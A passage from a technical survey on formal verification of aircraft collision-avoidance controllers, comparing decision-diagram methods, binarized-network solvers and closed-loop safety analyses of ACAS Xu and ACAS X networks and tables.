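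The case for the table is that it was calculated by weighing how likely and how bad many possible futures are. A short rule such as "do not turn for a distant, slow intruder" leaves out most of this. The rule can seem obvious and still be wrong when the ownship will reach the intruder in 49 seconds. A standards body has also reviewed the table, whereas Katz and colleagues wrote the ten properties to demonstrate a verifier.

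Katz and colleagues put the system's intended behaviour ahead of their written properties. They accepted the networks' behaviour when property 2 failed on almost every network they tested, and didn't ask for the networks to be changed. When property 8 failed, they planned to retrain the network, citing its disagreement with the table as evidence.

The case for checking the property is that the table is only as good as the model behind it. The calculation finds the best advisories for the costs and probabilities that the designers chose. If they set the cost of an alert too low or assumed that intruders turn less often than they do, the table will contain the best advisories for the wrong model. Checking an independent requirement can reveal such a mistake, but comparing a diagram with the table can't, because the diagram reproduces the mistake exactly.

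Whether the table or the properties should take priority depends on the purpose of the check. A compressed controller should behave like the original, so the table is the right standard for checking it. Boniol and colleagues compared their code with every table entry and didn't need any of the ten properties. The requirements for checking the original design's safety have to come from somewhere else, because the table is the design being checked.

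The ten properties need more work before they can serve that purpose. Each should state which previous advisories and values of τ it covers, and why. Specialists in collision avoidance could then examine the ten failures one state at a time. For example, if property 1 fails only when the ownship is heading for the intruder at nearly the same altitude, the property probably needs an extra condition. If it also fails when the aircraft are flying apart, the table's behavior needs an explanation.

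## Can a neural network be converted into a decision diagram?

An engineer could run an ACAS Xu network on every grid state, write its advisories into a table and convert that table into decision diagrams. Boniol and colleagues did the first half when comparing five networks with their corresponding tables. But the diagrams would describe the network only at the grid points, and listing every input soon becomes impossible, since 100 input bits have more than 10³⁰ patterns. A more useful conversion would start from the network's weights.

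Binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights and neuron outputs are either −1 or 1, can be converted into decision diagrams. Engineers use BNNs on small devices because they need little memory and power. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements in which BNNs ran up to 58 times faster than ordinary networks and used 1/32 of the memory.

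### A neuron that counts

A BNN neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Each product is 1 if the input equals its weight and −1 if it doesn't. If a of the inputs match their weights, the products add up to a − (n − a) = 2a − n, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when

a ≥ (n − b) / 2.

The neuron checks whether at least k of n bits are set, where each bit records whether an input matches its weight and k is (n − b)/2 rounded up. Most BNNs also rescale the total before taking its sign. This can change k or make the neuron count mismatches instead of matches, but the neuron still checks whether a count reaches a threshold.

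Take five inputs and b = 0, which gives k = 3. A BDD for this neuron only has to keep track of how many 1s and 0s it has read. Three 1s make the answer true, and three 0s make it false. While the answer is open, each count is 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine nodes:

| | No 0s so far | One 0 so far | Two 0s so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No 1s so far | test bit 1 | test bit 2 | test bit 3 |
| One 1 so far | test bit 2 | test bit 3 | test bit 4 |
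| Two 1s so far | test bit 3 | test bit 4 | test bit 5 |

Reading a 1 moves the path one row down, and reading a 0 moves it one column to the right. A path that exits the table at the bottom ends in true, and one that exits on the right ends in false. The full decision tree would have 31 nodes.

In general, the number of 1s can be anything from 0 to k − 1 and the number of 0s anything from 0 to n − k, which gives k(n − k + 1) nodes. A neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50 needs 2,550 nodes. The order of the bits does not affect the size, because only the counts matter. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* that a simple procedure builds this diagram in time proportional to its size.

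### From neurons to a network

The 2023 article extends *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper by the same group that introduced a tool of the same name for converting whole networks. The tool treats each layer of neurons, together with its rescaling step, as a block.

1. It gives each neuron in the first block an output bit and builds a diagram that is true when this bit agrees with the neuron's threshold test.
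2. It joins these diagrams with "and". The result is true for exactly those pairs of input and output patterns that the block can produce.
3. It does the same for the next block, whose inputs are the first block's outputs. It joins the two results with "and", then removes the bits in between by asking whether any setting of them satisfies both.
4. In the last layer, the class with the highest score wins. Comparing two classes is again a test of the form "at least k of n", because positions where both have the same weight cancel out. With ten classes, each class needs nine such comparisons.

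The result is one diagram per class, like the one diagram per advisory for the ACAS Xu tables.

The tool keeps the intermediate diagrams smaller in two ways. It repeatedly splits a block's neurons in half and then combines the parts, which was about twice as fast as adding neurons one at a time. It also works out which patterns can reach each block and ignores the rest. The 2023 version spreads the work over several processor cores, which helps with large networks. Building all the blocks at the same time didn't help, partly because the tool then can't rule out unreachable patterns.

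### How large a network can be

The diagrams for single neurons are small, but each "and" can multiply the sizes. Zhang and colleagues tested the conversion on networks that recognise handwritten digits from black-and-white images, with one input bit per pixel. These are the results for all possible images, with a limit of eight hours:

| Input bits | Neurons in later layers | Accuracy | Time | Nodes |
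| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 20, 10 | 12% | almost 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32, 10 | 29% | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32, 10 | 25% | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10, 10 | 27% | 10,925 s | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10, 10 | 49% | over 8 hours | – |

The networks that the tool converted completely are not much use as classifiers, since guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. It is also unclear whether the conversion was faster than running the network on every possible image. There are 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) images with 36 pixels, so three hours is 0.16 microseconds per image. A well-written loop might evaluate 35 binarized neurons in about that time.

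The tool does much better on the neighbourhood of a single image. Zhang and colleagues took ten images and considered every variant with at most r changed pixels. Average times for four of their networks were:

| Input bits | Neurons in later layers | Accuracy | r = 4 | r = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50, 20, 10 | 71% | 45 s | 12,491 s (1 of 10 timed out) |
| 100 | 100, 10 | 75% | 653 s | all 10 ran out of memory |
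| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 88% | 6.6 s | 238 s |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 87% | 17 s | 11,058 s (1 of 10 timed out) |

Across eight networks, the tool finished every case up to r = 4, 75 of 80 cases at r = 5 and 48 of 80 at r = 6. The networks with 784 inputs were easier for the tool than those with 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably matters most.

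An earlier method learned the diagram by querying the network as a black box. It took 403 seconds at r = 6 for a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. BDD4BNN took about three seconds for a larger network.

The main comparison is between BDD4BNN and NPAQ, which estimates the number of violations instead of counting them exactly. BDD4BNN finished all 120 tests with up to four changed pixels, while NPAQ finished 115. On average, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster, depending on the network and the maximum number of changed pixels.

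Many of these tests didn't need either tool, because a simple loop could check every variant of the image. An image with 100 pixels has only 5,051 variants with up to two changed pixels, and the 1,340-fold speed-up comes from a test of that size. With up to four changes, there are about 4.1 million variants. BDD4BNN took eleven minutes to verify the network with 100 hidden neurons, or 160 microseconds per variant. A loop that took 10 microseconds per variant would finish in 41 seconds.

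BDD4BNN is much faster than the same loop for 784-pixel images. An image has about 320 trillion variants with up to six pixels changed, and the loop would take a century to check them all. BDD4BNN took four minutes on the narrower of the two networks.

Zhang and colleagues also question NPAQ's accuracy. With the settings they used, its estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80 percent of the time, and it was within that range in 89 of 115 tests, or 77 percent. That is three tests short of 80 percent, which could easily be chance. The two tools may also have counted different things. According to the 2023 article, NPAQ counts images that the network classifies differently from the original image, whereas the 2021 paper compared the network's answers with the correct digit. The two counts differ whenever the network misclassifies the original, which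 happened for 14 of the 40 pairs of network and image in the 2021 paper's robustness tests.

### What the finished diagram is good for

Once the diagrams exist, counting violations takes a single pass. Zhang and colleagues found that building them took nearly all the time, and the remaining steps usually took less than ten seconds.

Each class has its own diagram, so the count can also separate harmless mistakes from serious ones. For example, near the test image of a 1, the narrower 784-pixel network sometimes gave a wrong answer after two changes, but that answer was always 2. For a collision-avoidance network, the same method could separate a turn that is too weak from a turn in the wrong direction.

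The tool can also find the largest distance at which the share of violations stays below a chosen limit. To extend the distance from r to r + 1, it converts only the images with exactly r + 1 changes and adds them to the existing diagrams. The diagrams can also be used to explain answers, for example by finding a minimal set of pixels that guarantees a particular answer whatever the other pixels are.

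### Using a solver instead

A decision diagram must cover every input in the region before it can be queried. A SAT solver, which searches for bit values that satisfy a logical formula, can stop at the first violation. The usual encoding of a BNN for such a solver translates each neuron into many small conditions with additional helper bits, so a few hundred neurons can produce millions of conditions.

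Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that keeps each neuron as one constraint and stores how many of its bits are 1 and how many are still undecided. The nine-node table contains the same information, but the solver stores it only for the combination of values it is currently trying. If the neuron with k = 3 must output 1 and two of its five bits are already 0, the solver immediately sets the other three to 1.

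If the solver finds a violation, anyone can check it by running the network. If it finds none, it writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step. This checker also works with whole neurons, and Yang and colleagues formally verified it down to its machine code.

The benchmark has 960 queries about small changes to an input. Of these, 125 have no violation, so answering them requires a proof that none exists. The counting task uses all 960.

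| Task | Certified by the new method | Certified by the best earlier method | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prove that there is no violation (125 queries) | 124 (99%) | 77 (62%) | 9 times |
| Estimate the number of violations (960 queries) | 827 (86%) | 41 (4%) | 218 times |

The speed-ups were calculated only from queries that both methods certified, so the figure of 218 is based on at most 41 queries. The earlier counting method produced estimates for 663 queries but could rarely certify them, because its certificates had to record the value of every helper bit. Another solver, RoundingSat, settled 123 of the 125 yes-or-no queries, but its checker confirmed only 67 of the proofs in time.

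Certification also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver rewrites "fewer than k bits are true" as a condition that enough of the negated bits are true. It negated the bits in the condition but not in the list it used to update its counters, so the counters and some of the values derived from them were wrong. Yang and colleagues say the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. They fixed it after running the benchmarks through the checker.

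The certified counts are estimates. The program adds random conditions that each remove about half of the remaining violations, until few enough are left to list. If m conditions leave v violations, the estimate is v × 2ᵐ. As with NPAQ, the estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80 percent. The certificate confirms that the program carried out the steps correctly, but it can't rule out an unlucky choice of random conditions. Exact counting is harder, and the exact counter Ganak finished only 424 of the 960 queries, without certificates.

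BDD4BNN gives exact counts but produces no certificate. Yang and colleagues did not test it, so there is no direct comparison. For a single yes-or-no question, the solver is probably the better choice, since it answered each of the 960 queries within 75 seconds when it wasn't writing proofs. A diagram is more attractive when an engineer needs exact counts or has many questions about the same region.

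Some networks combine binarized layers with ordinary ones, which makes them hard to express as formulas over bits. Amir and colleagues handle these networks by extending Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Their version treats the sign function, like a ReLU, as a choice between two linear cases.

### Neurons with real-valued weights

Counting no longer works if each input has its own weight. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, every combination of bits gives a different total, so a diagram may have to distinguish all of them.

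Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions and Its Application*, show that the diagram can stay small if the neuron's total never comes close to the threshold. They measure this with the margin ρ, the smallest distance between the total and the threshold for any input, divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For n inputs, the number of nodes is at most proportional to

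n (n + ln(1/ρ)) / ρ⁴.

This limit can be very loose. The neuron with k = 3 and n = 5 has a margin of 1/5, so the formula gives a limit of about 20,700 nodes, but nine are enough.

A bigger obstacle is that the method goes through all 2ⁿ input patterns of a neuron with n inputs. It therefore suits convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image. Tang and colleagues tested ten such networks that distinguish 0s from 1s in 16-by-16-pixel images. Each first-layer neuron takes input from nine pixels, which have 512 possible patterns.

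Their diagrams can test the same bit more than once on a path, so the same function can have several different diagrams. They turn the diagrams into logic circuits and connect these to represent the whole network. The circuits have between 1,595 and 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for an earlier method based on ordered BDDs. Computing how many pixels must change to alter the network's answer took one to two hours per network, somewhat less than with the earlier method.

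The circuit is exact for a network whose neurons output only −1 or 1. Tang and colleagues trained their networks with a smooth function and then replaced it with one that outputs only those two values, which lowered the accuracy from 99.73 to 99.22 percent in their example. A proof about the circuit therefore applies only if the altered network is the one in use.

### Converting part of a network

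If the whole network is too large to convert, another option is to convert only a part that makes many of the decisions. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (January 2026), Brassart and Simon train several small networks alongside a large one, all with yes-or-no outputs. The combined system outputs yes if any of the networks does.

A yes from a small network is therefore final. If its diagram proves that it outputs yes for every input in some set, the whole system does too. A proof that it outputs no doesn't extend to the whole system, because the large network can still output yes. In a collision-avoidance system, the diagram could prove that the aircraft always turns in certain encounters, but not that it never turns unnecessarily. The large network also can't correct a wrong yes from a small network.

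On four standard datasets, such as one for predicting income, a single small network made between 75 and 94 percent of the system's yes decisions. But it's uncertain how many of these decisions one could verify in practice. Brassart and Simon measured the time needed to convert a network with ten hidden neurons and one output:

| Input bits | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
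| Average time | 0.018 s | 0.18 s | 3.54 s | 102.5 s | 2,693 s |

The 94 percent figure comes from a dataset with 113 input bits. Brassart and Simon do not report the size of the small networks they trained on it or how long the conversion took. At the rate in the table, converting a network with ten hidden neurons and 113 inputs would be far from feasible.

### From ReLU networks to decision trees

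The ACAS Xu networks have real-valued inputs and ReLU units, so none of these methods applies to them directly. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions into decision trees. Each node of the tree compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a constant, rather than testing a bit.

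Their example has inputs x₀ and x₁, one hidden unit that computes ReLU(x₁), and three actions with scores of 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). The highest score wins. The tree first splits on the sign of the hidden unit's input, then on which score is higher:

- If x₁ ≤ 0, choose action 1.
- If 0 < x₁ ≤ 0.001, choose action 1.
- If x₁ > 0.001, choose action 3.

Before each split, the program uses linear programming to find and leave out any branch that no input can reach. No input leads to action 2, so it doesn't appear in the tree.

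Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every real-valued input, not only for points on a grid. Each path through the tree leads to a flat-sided region of inputs that all get the same action. If a property also describes a flat-sided region, one linear program per path can check it.

The tests used two standard control problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill, which has two inputs, and balancing a pole on a cart, which has four. Every conversion took less than a minute. With the tree, checking the controllers' behaviour over many steps was up to 21 times faster for the car, but at most twice as fast for the pole.

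The number of inputs is the main limit on conversion. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the tree's maximum size is polynomial in layer width, but the exponent is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of hidden layers. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the exponent is 30 and the maximum is about 10⁴⁰ nodes. The actual tree would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, but Chang and colleagues did not try a network of this size.

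## Can either method verify a whole sequence of decisions?

The ten ACAS Xu properties concern single decisions, but each advisory affects the state in which the system makes the next one. Proving that no collision follows requires closed-loop verification, which analyses the whole loop of decisions and movements.

### How correct decisions can end in a collision

For example, a car is on a two-lane road with a broken-down truck in the left lane. Each second, the car moves one space closer to the truck and its controller decides whether to change lanes. The property to check is "when the truck is ahead in the car's lane, change lanes".

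A controller that changes lanes every second has this property in every state. But if the car starts in the right lane, three spaces from the truck, it is in the left lane at two spaces and the right lane at one, then changes lanes again and hits the truck.

A better property would have caught the mistake by requiring the controller to choose the action that puts the car in the right lane when it is one space from the truck, but finding that property requires working out how the car moves. The alternative is to follow the controller's decisions from every possible starting state and check whether any path leads to a collision. Researchers have used both approaches on aircraft.

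### Searching with decision diagrams

A BDD can store a set of states as a function that is true for the states in the set. In the car example, two bits can store the distance (0 to 3) and one bit the lane. The set "distance 3, either lane" needs only two nodes, because the diagram doesn't have to test the lane.

A second diagram stores the transition relation, a function of the bits of two states that is true if the system can go from the first to the second in one step. To find all the successors of a set, the program combines the set and the relation with "and", then removes the bits of the first state, keeping each second state for which some setting of those bits makes the result true. This handles the whole set at once, however many states it contains.

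The program repeats this step until the set includes an unsafe state or no new states appear. For the car, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Controller that always changes lanes | Controller that only leaves the left lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | distance 3, either lane | distance 3, either lane |
| 1 | distance 2, either lane | distance 2, right lane |
| 2 | distance 1, either lane | distance 1, right lane |
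| 3 | distance 0, either lane: collision | distance 0, right lane: passed safely |

*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) applies this search to controllers made of several decision trees. Each tree gives every action a score, and the controller takes the action with the highest total. For example, if three trees score two actions (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5), the totals are 12 and 14, so the controller takes the second action.

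At each step, the program groups the current states by the action the controller chooses, then applies only that action's moves to each group. If an action can have several outcomes, the search includes them all. It drops states that have reached the goal, since the property only covers what happens before then.

The algorithm as printed stops only when two successive sets are equal, so it would run forever on a system that alternates between two different sets. Recording all the states reached so far avoids this.

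### Three ways to encode the controller

The search needs a diagram for each action that shows where the controller chooses it. Schubert and Höller build these diagrams in three ways.

One way to build each action's diagram is to go through the combinations of branches in the trees and keep track of the range of inputs that leads to each. Once the winning action is certain, the program adds that range to the action's diagram, even if it hasn't reached the end of every tree. For example, if one action leads by 13 points and the remaining trees can reduce its lead by at most 12, the program can stop there.

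Another way is to turn each tree into an algebraic decision diagram (ADD) whose end points hold the scores. The program adds these diagrams together, replaces each list of totals with the winning action, and extracts a BDD for each action.

Both approaches cover the whole state space before the search begins. The incremental version also adds ADDs, but at each step it builds diagrams that are correct only for the states just reached. These diagrams may give any answer for other states, which usually makes them smaller.

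### Results on the same controllers

Schubert and Höller tested 30 controllers from an existing benchmark, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. They compared their program with predicate abstraction, which groups states that satisfy the same conditions and searches the groups. The groups allow every path the real system can take, and possibly some it can't.

These are some of the harder cases. BW stands for Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks. The column for the whole state space gives the fastest of eight versions. "Failed" means the program ran out of time or memory.

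| Task | Trees | Maximum depth | Whole state space | Incremental | Predicate abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BW-6 | 20 | 8 | failed | 138 s | 3,153 s |
| BW-6 | 10 | 10 | 430 s | 12 s | 2,118 s |
| BW-8 | 30 | 8 | failed | 1,459 s | 12,140 s |
| BW-8 | 5 | 6 | 8 s | 10 s | failed |
| BW-8 | 30 | 15 | 4,339 s | failed | failed |
| BW-8 | 20 | 8 | failed | failed | failed |
| Transport | 10 | 4 | 3 s | 2 s | 1,075 s |
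| Transport | 20 | 15 | 3,472 s | failed | failed |

The incremental version's main advantage is speed, since it settled 27 of the 30 controllers and predicate abstraction settled 26. Another version settled two of the three controllers that the incremental version did not, by working through the branches without ADDs. The other ADD versions ran out of memory on both, and the incremental version probably did too.

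One controller remains undecided, but the incremental search ruled out unsafe paths of up to 28 steps. An unfinished search can therefore still guarantee safety for a limited number of steps.

The comparison is fair in that both programs checked the same controllers. But the results don't show how binary decision diagrams would compare with the verifiers used on ACAS Xu, because predicate abstraction is not an interval method and none of the controllers is a neural network.

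### Why aircraft are harder

In these benchmarks, every variable is an integer and every move leads to another integer state. Aircraft, however, can move to positions between grid points, so many different encounters round to the same grid state, and a second later they may round to different ones.

A transition relation for ACAS Xu would have to include all of these possibilities. Suppose grid distances are 1,000 feet apart and an intruder approaches at 100 feet per second. An encounter close to the edge of a cell crosses into the next one within a second, so the relation must allow that move. But the search could then repeat the move every second, as if the intruder were approaching ten times faster. The proof would still be valid if the search found no collision, but any collision it did find might be impossible in reality.

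### Rounding the state and searching backwards

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoid this problem by rounding the state only when the controller uses it. Their program tracks the aircraft's movements without rounding. Within each rounded cell the network always gives the same advisory, so the program can run the network once per cell and doesn't need a neural-network verifier.

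They make favourable assumptions about the flight:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed. It follows each advisory immediately and turns at exactly the advised rate.
- After a clear-of-conflict advisory, the ownship flies straight.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft either stay at the same altitude or approach each other vertically, in which case τ falls by one each second.

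A collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when τ is 0. The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. The program divides the possible collisions into 1,267,200 pieces according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether τ changes.
2. For each piece, it calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a given turn, the movement is a linear transformation of positions and velocities, so the program can reverse it exactly.
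3. It runs the networks on every cell that these earlier states touch, and keeps the cells where the advisory matches the turn.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, it has found a complete path to a collision.

The program found such paths in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

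In one case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind an ownship flying at 114 feet per second. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. But the networks advise a series of right turns that take the ownship back into the intruder's path, and a minute after the start the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

None of the ten properties applies to this encounter. Property 6 requires a clear-of-conflict advisory when the intruder is distant and not ahead, but Katz and colleagues limited it to aircraft on almost opposite headings.

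Another collision happens at the end of a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right as the intruder's direction passes from −π to π. These two values describe the same direction, directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the collision.

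### What the search proved

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Their program then proved that the networks with rounding were safe, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision with the original networks in control.

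The proof can miss collisions because the program checks for them only once per second. Two aircraft that approach each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say existing techniques could extend the analysis to the time between checks. Even without that extension, the collisions they found are real under their assumptions.

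Random simulations would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing. In 150 million encounters at the same altitude, no ownship that collided was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

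They also compare their method with an earlier one by Julian and Kochenderfer, which used interval bounds to analyse a simpler horizontal system with fixed speeds. The earlier analysis took 227 processor hours, while the decision-diagram method took 61 seconds for the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds. If all 128 virtual processors were busy, those 61 seconds amount to about 2.2 processor hours, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure. The interval method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, and it doesn't need a rounding step in the controller.

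Bak and Tran point out that a network with a rounding step behaves like a large lookup table, so an engineer could adapt the search to use a table or a BDD as the controller. Decision diagrams might also help to store the sets of aircraft positions. For this purpose, Bak's poster *CAREER*, about a research project that began in 2023, proposes a type of BDD whose nodes test linear constraints.

### Proving a rule before checking the controller

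The other approach is to find a rule for single decisions that is strong enough to prevent every future collision. The proof is by induction. It defines a set of safe states that contains no collisions, and shows that every action the rule allows in a safe state leads to another safe state. A controller that starts in a safe state and always follows the rule can then run forever without a collision.

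Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used this approach on the tables of the ACAS X version for airliners. That version tells pilots to climb or descend instead of turning. The main assumptions are:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed, with no change in its rate of climb or descent.
- The ownship flies straight when seen from above, but its vertical speed can change.
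- The pilot starts to follow an ordinary advisory within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. For a strengthened advisory, the limits are three seconds and a third of gravity.
- The sensors are perfect.

Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Once the pilot responds, the ownship's lowest possible path curves until the aircraft reaches that rate, then continues in a straight line. At each point on the path, Jeannin and colleagues draw a collision zone that extends 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet above and below. If the intruder always stays below or to the side of these zones, the advisory is safe.

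They proved this rule with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous movement with discrete decisions. They then compared it with the advisories at the points in the score table, whose larger part has about 38 million points. Some regions of the table were provably safe. In others, they found advisories that could lead to a collision and reported them to the developers.

Checking the points doesn't fully check the system, because this version of ACAS X interpolates between them. An advisory that ranks second at two neighbouring points can rank first halfway between them if the two points have different top-ranked advisories.

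The 2015 rule also rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even when ACAS X would correct it in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) adds a version that accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the collision.

### Applying the rule to neural networks

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the same kind of rule to check neural networks. Its method, VerSAILLE, turns a proven rule into a query that asks whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any safe state. If it never does, the safety proof for the rule also applies to the network, with no time limit.

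Such queries are difficult for most neural-network verifiers, which accept only linear conditions. An accelerating aircraft follows a curve, so the query contains squares and products of variables. A second method, Mosaic, approximates the curves with straight lines and splits the query into linear queries that the verifier nnenum can check. For the aircraft networks, a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic needed about 19,000.

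The approximation can produce false counterexamples, so Mosaic checks each one against the original curves. This check uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in a small region around the counterexample. It was necessary for one of the two safety proofs in the table below.

Teuber and colleagues tested networks that issue vertical advisories. Each network has 270 ReLU units. They used the 2015 rule and assumed that the intruder flies level. The results cover altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

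| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Four strengthened advisories | unsafe | 3.66 to 4.89 h each | 5,259 to 11,323 each |

Teuber and colleagues ignore clear-of-conflict advisories when judging whether a network is safe, so a network that always advised clear of conflict would pass. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found violations even for the two networks listed as safe in the table.

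Breaking the rule can cause a collision, but doesn't always, since a later advisory may correct the mistake. In one example, the network tells a pilot to descend after an earlier advisory to climb, and the aircraft collide six seconds later.

Teuber and colleagues object that Bak and Tran, by rounding the state, analyse a substitute for the real system. The objection is fair for the safety proof unless the controller used in flight includes the same rounding step. It doesn't affect the collisions, which also happened with the original networks.

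### Where automatic tools stand in 2026

Most closed-loop tools for neural networks work forwards from a range of starting states. At each step, they calculate bounds on the network's output and on the resulting movement, which give the range of states for the next step. The error in these bounds can grow with every step until the tool can no longer rule out a violation.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition for such tools, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The results were almost the same as in 2025, although one tool became much faster on several benchmarks. No tool could verify a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, whose speed limit is a nonlinear function of position.

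The aircraft benchmark uses small networks that issue vertical advisories. The intruder flies level towards the ownship, which has a constant horizontal speed. The vertical separation starts between 129 and 133 feet, and the task is to prove that it stays above 100 feet for ten one-second steps. In the benchmark, the pilot can choose between several accelerations, but the tools simplified this by always using the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

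| Initial vertical speed of the ownship | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −19.5 ft/s | safe | safe |
| −22.5 ft/s | safe | violation |
| −25.5 ft/s | violation | violation |
| −28.5 ft/s | violation | violation |

The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach solved all eight cases in less than half a second each. These results assume the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together at that moment. A violation is conclusive because the pilot is allowed to choose that acceleration. The safety results are weaker because they don't cover every sequence of choices the pilot could make, and the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together now may lead to a better advisory a second later. The proofs also cover only ten seconds and a four-foot range of starting altitudes.

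### Intruders that manoeuvre

All of these aircraft analyses assume that the intruder flies a simple course. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer warn in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) that earlier safety guarantees have limited relevance to real encounters because they severely restrict how the intruder can manoeuvre.

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, includes a small example in which an intruder tries to hit the ownship. The two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The ownship can accelerate slightly harder than the intruder. Its controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units.

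Genin and colleagues divided the possible states into 23.2 million cells and selected the 185,000 critical ones, where the ownship can escape only if it takes the right action immediately. An SMT solver proved that the network takes a safe action throughout 21,400 of these cells, or about 12 percent. It found counterexamples in more than 90 percent of the rest, though some may be false alarms because the solver used an approximate boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Only 9.9 percent of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cell, so a network with this many possible failures could still do well in most simulations.

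## What makes each method run out of time or memory?

Most of the aircraft analyses so far involve about half a dozen variables and networks with a few hundred neurons. On larger problems, both methods can need exponentially more time or memory in the worst case. A decision diagram grows with the number of partial results it must distinguish as it tests the bits, while a neural-network verifier slows down as its bounds leave the signs of more neurons undecided.

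### The search for a good bit order

The thirty state bits of an ACAS Xu table can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, so no program can try them all. A reliable shortcut is also unlikely, because deciding whether a given order can be improved is NP-complete, as Chakraborty and colleagues note. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be quickly translated into it. No known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

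BDD libraries use heuristics to order the bits. A common one, Rudell's sifting, moves bits through the order by swapping neighbours and looks for positions that make the diagram smaller. Each swap is fast because it changes only two levels of the diagram. Sifting doesn't guarantee the best order, so the diagrams that Boniol and colleagues reordered may still be larger than necessary.

### Functions without a good order

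For some functions, every order is bad. The standard example is multiplication, for which Bryant proved exponential growth in any order.

A neuron's weighted sum can also make the diagram very large. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 keep the diagram small if it tests the heaviest bit first, because the neuron just compares a binary number with a constant. But in the 1990s, Hosaka, Takenaga and colleagues constructed weights for which the diagram grows exponentially with the square root of the number of bits, whatever order it tests them in.

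These results describe what happens as numbers get longer, and the ACAS Xu variables have only four to six bits each. Suppose a property applies only when the aircraft could meet before they lose their vertical separation:

ρ ≤ (v_own + v_int) · τ

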